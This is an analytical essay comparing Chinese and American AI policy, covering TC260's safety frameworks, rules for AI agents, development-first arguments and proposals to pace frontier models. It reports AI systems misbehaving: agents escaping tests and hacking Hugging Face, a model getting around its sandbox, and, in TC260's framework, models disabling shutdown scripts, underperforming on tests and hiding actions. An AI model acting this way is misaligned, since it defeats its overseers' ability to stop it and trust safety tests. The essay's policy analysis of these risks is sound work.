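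CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about content, and adds that it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models. The focus on content predates chatbots. Sheehan's *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) points out that the first two AI regulations already required "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms (the Chinese word is again *anquan*), and that these evaluations were also meant to stop politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content.

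### Rules for AI agents

Tests of what a chatbot writes are of limited use for AI agents, which can delete files, spend money or attack a computer without writing a forbidden sentence. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planners and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from agent misbehavior, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say.

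Suppose an agent managing a hospital's computers starts deleting backups to free up space. Under the policy, its developer should be able to see this happening, halt the agent and restore the files. The three agencies list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Since they expect developers to recover from such an event, they seem to mean something less serious than a permanent loss of control.

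The policy is hard to enforce as written because a duty to "improve" sets no level that a developer must reach. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the document as guidelines. Firmer rules may follow, as China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. It would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. The standard would formally rank above the chatbot standard, which is only recommended. Its effect on severe risk will depend on whether the drafters include tests for behaviour such as escaping from a closed environment, with pass marks as exact as those for prohibited content.

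Chinese officials have reasons to want such tests. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the closed environment that the British AI Security Institute was testing it in. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that leave their test environments and attack real systems. China relies on developers' duties, official standards and outside testing. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

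### Loss of control in the three frameworks

The idea that AI might escape human control entered Chinese policy gradually. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay "always under human control", and Xi Jinping repeated the principle in October 2023. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety in one of its main policy documents. Sheehan infers what this meant from its place in a passage on public safety, close to food and drug safety and biosecurity. That placement suggests the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, as does its treatment of AI-generated content in a different section. But the signals were mixed, because an official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international relations.

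Two months later TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and eventually compete with humans for control. The second version, from September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing these things, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A later commentary on the CAC's website explained that this principle was about threats to human survival.

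Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) describes the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers see AI risks, including their growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. This version also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that TC260 recognises both main routes to an AI catastrophe (loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction) and calls for guidelines on catastrophic risk that different parties can agree on.

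On 14 September 2026 the committee published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Some of the dangers it describes had already occurred. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when a user told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue. The reports also describe models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests.

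In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed their ability to predict and control it. In the first version, the committee wrote about what some future AI might do.

In the opening paragraph of its principles, TC260 makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence gives development and safety equal weight, and makes preventing risks the starting point and the goal of governance. People could cite it in support of almost any policy. It leaves open the hard case of whether a developer should release a model that is both very useful and possibly dangerous.

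TC260's framework covers far more than severe risk. Its list of risks that come from the technology itself includes the possibility that "individual countries" will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off China's supply of chips, software and services. Few Americans would call this a safety problem, but the committee treats it as a supply-chain weakness, alongside hidden flaws in chips and faulty software components. The grouping looks natural in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security. The word's breadth also lets officials present American chip restrictions as a source of AI risk. The day before the framework came out, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

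TC260 is more even-handed about open-weight models than Chinese companies, which often promote them as easier to inspect. It acknowledges the usual dangers of releasing a model's weights, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly check safety rules that a company designs alone.

The longest practical advice concerns agents, and the third version has an annex on managing them. It advises operators to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a human approve its riskiest actions, and withdraw its credentials when it is taken out of service. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, compares this to personnel management.

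None of the three frameworks is legally binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the third version on state television as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, according to 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen adds that following it will help companies win users' trust. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot may also feel pressure to follow it. The annual updates also help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

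Ideas in the frameworks can become rules. The principle of preventing loss of control appeared in September 2025, the policy on agents followed eight months later, and a mandatory standard is now in preparation. Ideas can also drop out during drafting. The technical document that preceded the chatbot standard had a passage on deception and biological weapons, but the national standard does not.

It is also unclear how urgent loss of control seems to the people who will write the next rules. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI risk, so its selection favours encouraging ones. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports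 that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank made that ranking before the incidents of summer 2026.

### The general AI law

A general AI law could give the frameworks' principles legal force, but China still doesn't have one. Singer and Sheehan link the delay to the years when the government wanted Chinese companies to catch up with American ones and preferred to adjust existing rules. A common phrase in Party circles at the time was "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

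The draft AI law disappeared from the State Council's plan in 2025, but in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Research is an early stage, and a diplomat cannot commit the legislature. For now, a compulsory test for loss of control would have to come through a narrower rule, most likely the standard on agents.

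## The two governments' case for putting development first

The American and Chinese governments both want to develop and spread AI quickly and fit their regulation to that aim, but they justify this differently. Trump and his allies argue that binding rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. Chinese officials argue that a capable state can promote AI and control it at the same time.

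### The American case

American officials begin their case with the rewards of being first in AI. On the website for its *AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Trump made the same argument in September 2026: "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

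Officials expect many of these benefits to come through exports. They argue that a friendly country that builds its data centres with American chips and runs its ministries on American models will depend on the United States, while one that can't get them will turn to China. The argument is more convincing for chips than for models. Replacing a data centre is very expensive, but a company can often switch models fairly easily, so American developers have to stay ahead in models.

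Trump's allies also argue that mandatory rules would slow the leading country down. In August 2026, David Sacks attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for a body that would test and approve AI models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Sacks predicted that models would queue for testing, that approval could take years, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and that China would win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him at length.

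Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind, so even a six-month wait before release could erase most of the American lead in what customers can buy. But the lead in research might shrink much less, because a company could keep training its next model during the wait.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar argument when AI companies themselves asked for a slowdown in September. He told CNN that China "will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Johnson accepts that AI needs guardrails, but on the morning of the White House Accord he said he hoped they would be voluntary, because the companies wanted to reassure investors and consumers anyway (Political Wire, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'*, 2026).

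That hope rests on the idea that companies have good reasons to police themselves. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safeguards can keep up. Sacks replied on 13 September that they should go ahead and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He wrote that a company whose product enables a serious cyberattack faces huge lawsuits, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he thought giving up some capability for reliability was good business. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post.

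Johnson added that Congress knows less about the technology than the companies do, and that the companies don't agree on what the guardrails should be (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

The threat of lawsuits probably makes companies more careful about ordinary harms. It protects less well against severe risks, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company bankrupted by a thousand deaths would pay no more for a million. The administration has also proposed to weaken the threat by shielding developers from state penalties for other people's unlawful use of their models. This shield could cover many of the cyberattacks Sacks has in mind.

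Sacks's advice to slow down is also hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because a six-month pause delays development by six months whether a regulator orders it or two companies choose it. A defender could answer that companies can end a voluntary pause as soon as it becomes dangerous, while a new agency would probably be permanent.

The last American argument is that early rules favour incumbents. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and said the resulting state laws were hurting startups. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, acknowledged in 2018 that a social media company as large as his had the resources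 to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle (Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026)).

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. California's SB 53 already applies its full duties only to developers above such a threshold. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against a general approval system than against existing state laws.

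Sacks makes a better point when he objects that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But the Accord he praised lets each company hire its own auditor, so the voluntary system has this problem as well.

### The Chinese case

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, sets out the Chinese case. Xi put innovation and development first among his four points and safety second. He compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Since he was speaking to foreign guests at the launch of a new international AI organisation, the speech is better evidence of how China wants others to see its policy than of how officials settle arguments at home.

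Chinese officials claim that development and security support each other. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China puts equal emphasis on the two. Lu Wei, vice chairman of an industry association that the internet regulator supervises, goes further. "High-level security does not constrain innovation—it safeguards innovation," he said, as quoted by Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Clear limits could do this by keeping companies from building a business around something the government later bans.

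The benefit depends on the limits being stable, and China's have often changed. Sheehan finds in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that erratic and mostly unfriendly policymaking between 2018 and 2023 left many private investors feeling burned. Lu's claim is also more plausible for some kinds of security than others. A hospital is more likely to buy an AI system that protects patient records, but a rule against discussing Tiananmen does little for innovation. *Mint* notes that restrictions on data and content can hold back consumer products, and that compliance costs can favour big companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, a point close to Sacks's complaint about American rules.

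The second Chinese premise is that the state can steer development and security together. Xi credited China's progress to the "interplay between an efficient market and a well-functioning government". Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, helped develop the idea of "agile governance", which he discusses in the Sinica podcast episode *Agile Governance*. The idea responds to the widening gap between the speed of AI and that of regulation. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry, describes the same gap in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026) and wants rules that ensure safety while helping innovation.

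The habit of regulating one narrow problem at a time and revising the rules quickly fits this idea. Johnson and Xue and Wang start from much the same observation, that lawmakers can't keep up with AI. Johnson concludes that Congress should let companies lead, while Xue and Wang conclude that the government should regulate more flexibly.

According to a paraphrase in Sputnik's *China Opposes Creation of Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), Premier Li Qiang added in November 2026 that security should become stricter as innovation speeds up. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but if the paraphrase is accurate, Li's principle is nearly the opposite of Trump's view that rules might spoil rapid progress.

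Finally, Chinese officials insist that AI must stay under human control. Xi said it must "always" do so, and he listed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means. Li said that people must not become "mere appendages of technology", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). The officials support both human control and rapid deployment because they generally regard advanced AI as powerful but manageable.

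Some of that confidence may come from having less advanced models. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that American developers might see risks that Chinese developers cannot, because American models are more advanced. He concluded that Chinese companies may need to speed up until they can see those risks too (The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*). This is a questionable way to manage risk, because a company that first encounters a serious control problem in its most powerful model may have little time to solve it. Xu may also be underestimating Chinese models, since Kimi K3 had already got around its test environment.

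### Two industrial policies

Both governments also use industrial policy, which is government action to build up a chosen industry or spread its products. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* leaves the building of frontier models to private companies and proposes to help them through faster environmental permits for data centres, federal land to put them on, and a larger electricity grid. Private investors supply most of the money. In 2024 they put nearly twelve times as much into AI in the United States as in China.

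The plan also promotes adoption. It identifies slow uptake in large organisations, especially in health care, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. It directs federal agencies to give frontier models, as far as practicable, to all employees whose work could benefit. It also calls for the government to work with developers to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks.

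China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council published on 26 August 2025, focuses less on frontier models than on spreading AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and wants China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. The plan doesn't define penetration precisely, so a factory whose managers draft emails with a chatbot might count the same as one whose production line would stop without AI.

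Sheehan thinks the precise targets matter less than the signal they send. He describes such plans as "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority and local officials, businesses and universities compete to act on it, partly because success helps officials get promoted. After the 2017 national AI plan, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Many such projects are wasteful, but Sheehan believes that the 2017 plan and an earlier one for the internet did speed up their industries.

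AI Plus has less funding. Government revenue in China fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, according to figures Sheehan cites. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicted that the plan would fall short for this reason. Restaurants could join a payment app in the 2010s with little effort, but a hospital needs months or years to fit AI into its medical work, and that work needs funding before it pays off. Sheehan's case for optimism is that rich cities such as Shenzhen could solve the practical problems first, and private companies would then spread the results.

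Later figures look better for the plan, but they are hard to interpret and don't show how much institutions depend on AI. Chinese figures from before Xi's speech put AI adoption in major industries above 80% (Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026)). If they used the same measure as AI Plus, China had passed its 2027 target early. Officials also say the amount of text and other data AI models process each day in China has grown more than a thousandfold in two years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026).

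The AI Plus plan also includes a sentence about reducing AI's effect on employment. Sheehan finds it significant because Chinese policy discussions had mostly ignored job losses until recently. Then taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and he heard that the economic planners were increasingly worried.

### When growth, safety and security conflict

Both governments say they value growth and protection, so their priorities are clearest when they have to give something up. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning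 and no specific explanation.

Three weeks earlier, Trump had shelved the first version of his order on voluntary testing because it "could've been a blocker". *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that some companies had wanted 14 days instead of the draft's 90. So the administration considered an optional delay of up to three months too great a burden, but was willing to make a leading American company's newest models unavailable overnight. In these two cases it ranked security against foreigners first, growth second and safety testing third. The Commerce order also weakens the claim that the American approach gives companies more freedom, because a company can plan around a known approval process much more easily than around an order that arrives 90 minutes before it takes effect.

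The Chinese government's treatment of DeepSeek shows a similar preference. After R1 made the company famous in early 2025, authorities in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a broader tendency to treat AI as a national security matter. Such measures make it harder for DeepSeek to raise money and exchange ideas abroad, so the authorities accepted that a company they were proud of might grow more slowly.

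With the Commerce order and the restrictions on DeepSeek, both governments were protecting a valuable technology from foreigners. Neither measure required a test of whether a model would obey the people running it. China's government has been more flexible about political control. For example, it softened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

### Whether policy follows confidence

The 2023 decision is part of a cycle that Singer and Sheehan trace through four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders thought the country was behind in AI, so they invested heavily and regulated little. By 2021 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% that year. The government felt able to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion, stop its affiliate Ant Group from listing shares, and write the first rules on algorithms.

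ChatGPT ended that confidence in late 2022. Economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June, so the leadership loosened control to help companies catch up. The fourth period began with the release of R1 in early 2025. China's leaders now felt strong in AI, which gave them a reason to tighten control again, but the economy was still weak, which gave them a reason not to.

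The theory explains the softened draft of 2023 well, but four periods are a small sample for testing it. The first period fits less well, because policy was at its loosest while the economy was growing at about 6.5% a year. Perhaps the leaders' view of the technology matters more than the economy, or perhaps there was less AI to regulate then.

The evidence since Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 is mixed. The State Council launched its AI Plus plan in August 2025, but regulators have also issued a policy on agents and begun drafting a mandatory standard for them. Rising confidence could explain the new controls, but the hacking incidents of summer 2026 could also explain at least the most recent ones.

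In Singer and Sheehan's account, China's leaders regulate AI more when they feel ahead. American policy has also swung back and forth, but national confidence explains it less well. Biden imposed reporting duties in 2023, when American companies were well ahead, which seems to fit the Chinese pattern. But Trump revoked them on his first day back in office, and the simplest explanation is the change of party. In May 2026, he gave America's lead as a reason to avoid new oversight.

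Alarming events seem to matter more in Washington. The testing order followed the launch of Mythos, and CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* calls it a "stark pivot" for an administration that had openly dismissed AI safety policy. A former official told the outlet that the administration's early rhetoric against guardrails had limited its options. The Accord came after AI agents had hacked other companies. Even before the November elections, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker. Even among Republicans, support for putting development first is not solid.

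### The long-run relationship each government expects

American officials promise a "Golden Age" of innovation and human flourishing, but they seldom describe in detail the society they expect. Their policies imply that private companies would decide what to build, without needing a licence, unless national security officials intervene. Courts, customers and auditors hired by the companies would hold them accountable for harm. Institutions would depend heavily on AI by choice, and a person who dislikes one company's product could try another. Being able to switch is little help to someone whose employer or insurer chose the product, though the administration would let states keep their general consumer protection laws.

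Sacks sees the state as the main long-run danger. In November 2026, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it to suppress dissenting views, leading to a "surveillance and censorship state". This fear is plausible, since Chinese officials do use their country's filing system to hold back chatbots over what they write. But a regulator with a narrow legal power to test for help with biological weapons would have much less room to censor.

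Johnson assumes that companies can halt their AI work at any time. Sacks is less sure that people will still be able to correct AI. He worries that a developer might train a superintelligent system to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, but he opposes the kind of agency that could check for this before release.

The Chinese leadership expects companies to build AI within limits the state sets and to answer to regulators when something goes wrong. It also wants institutions to come to rely on AI almost everywhere, on a set schedule. People can complain to a provider or turn off some features, but officials decide which uses are acceptable.

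Xi speaks of human control, and the state would hold most of the tools he lists for keeping it. If those tools work, officials could correct a dangerous system quickly, but the public would have a harder time correcting the officials because it cannot vote them out. The government has also set a numerical target and a deadline for AI adoption. Human control is still a principle that the government has no way to measure, so officials could meet the adoption target while human control weakened.

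## The case for binding limits on the most capable models

Advocates of binding limits think that lawsuits, customers and voluntary promises will not make frontier models safe enough. Their argument usually has five premises:

1. Frontier models may soon be able to cause severe harm.
2. Developers cannot yet show that these models are under control.
3. Competition stops any one company from waiting until it can.
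4. Governments must therefore set limits for every company.
5. The limits will hold only if the United States and China both keep them.

The danger became easier to argue for in the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei, writing on 12 September, worries that within 6 to 12 months (March 2027 at the earliest) a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions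 of dollars of damage.

The argument about control relies on missing evidence. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei admitting that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models. A developer therefore can't rule out by looking inside that the models are out of control, though this doesn't show that they are. How much that matters depends on who bears the burden of proof, so someone who thinks critics should have to prove danger first can accept the premise and still oppose limits.

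The premise about competition describes a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios notes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

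Companies can briefly delay training, though. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. But Amodei thinks greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two of safety work, and no company has offered to wait that long alone.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By mid-September it had nearly 1,400.

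Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the effort, writing that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow AI development, but weaker evidence that they want binding limits now.

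Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments have to prepare early for a slowdown. If they wait until they need one, they may be unable to coordinate, or may have to slow down by much worse means.

The supporters also want time for different things. Altman said that pacing might give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, for example by fixing software that a new model could break into. A delay before public release would help with that. Amodei mainly wants time to make the models themselves safer. A release delay would help much less with that, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

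### Amodei's proposals

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

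His September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

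Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, partly answers this objection by outlining legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises the proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies, which would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its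 successor.

Letting officials block a model's release in advance would be a large change, since neither California's nor New York's frontier law allows it. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. He disagrees with the Trump administration on both points.

The waiting period would limit how often a new model can start improving the next. A 90-day wait after each model would allow a company at most four such rounds a year, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. Since training and testing take time too, a 14-day wait probably doesn't slow any company much at present. It would matter more if AI shortened the time between models from months to weeks. Legislators would also have to define what counts as a new model, or a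 company could avoid the wait by making many small updates to an old one.

Anthropic's lobbying has made some people doubt that it wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but notes that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

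### A full stop

Other advocates of limits think Amodei's plan is too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and make developers criminally and civilly liable for illegal things their systems do.

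Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to the proposed method of approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so this method could let companies continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

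Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that it would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

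Westover and Sheffield's objection is serious, because Amodei himself argues for slowing down on the grounds that the science of control is immature. A regulator with the power to block unsafe models still needs a way to recognise them. But a temporary pause only postpones this problem. Congress would have to decide what developers must show before they can resume, which would probably involve the same kinds of tests. The permanent ban also needs a definition of superintelligence that engineers can apply before they finish building it.

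### The dispute over the American lead

Amodei believes that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China. To make that lead "as large as possible", he asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic similarly argues, in two scenarios for 2028, that a commanding lead would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race.

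He hopes for an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only about three to eight months in mid-2026. On his own reasoning, the United States would have to widen its lead considerably or reach an agreement with China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would probably make slower progress if American companies slowed down, because they learn a great deal from American models. It concludes that the United States may be able to regulate without an agreement. If so, someone could reject the last premise of the argument and still support binding American limits.

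Other advocates of caution think that seeking a bigger lead makes an agreement harder to reach. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window", and cites a report that China might then act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI. He also argues that Amodei's essay is contradictory because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet treats it as an obedient weapon of the state when he writes about China.

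In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the case for chip controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate after being labelled a "grave danger". He would rather emphasise what both countries stand to lose, as in Cold War arms control talks.

Amodei replies that the danger is real whatever one calls it. He thinks Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if China had the best AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. In November he again supported seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

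Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take a position between these two in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions during talks because they protect the lead. Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of restrictions to bargain, which works only if the United States is willing to drop the threat once China agrees.

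### The Chinese response

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) often hears people say that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them admit they know little about China. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) find that China's official answer was hostile, but that many people in Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of pacing without rejecting it.

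The summer's calls for pacing, including the employees' letter, got some press coverage in China but no official statements. Amodei's September essay, which combined pacing with measures against China, got a response within days. The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War script". The commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" (Channel NewsAsia, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

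Sheehan and Zhuang note that these attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and very little about pacing itself. Beijing might therefore respond differently to a proposal without the chip controls, although nobody has tested this with an equally prominent proposal.

Outside government, some doubt Amodei's motives and others doubt that a slowdown could work. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to. American advocates use a similar premise about competition to argue for binding rules, but Ma uses it to dismiss the proposal. A state newspaper chooses whom it quotes, so its experts may not be typical.

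Some influential members of China's AI policy community privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Such conversations can reveal views that people won't express in public, but they don't show how widespread those views are or whether China's leaders share them.

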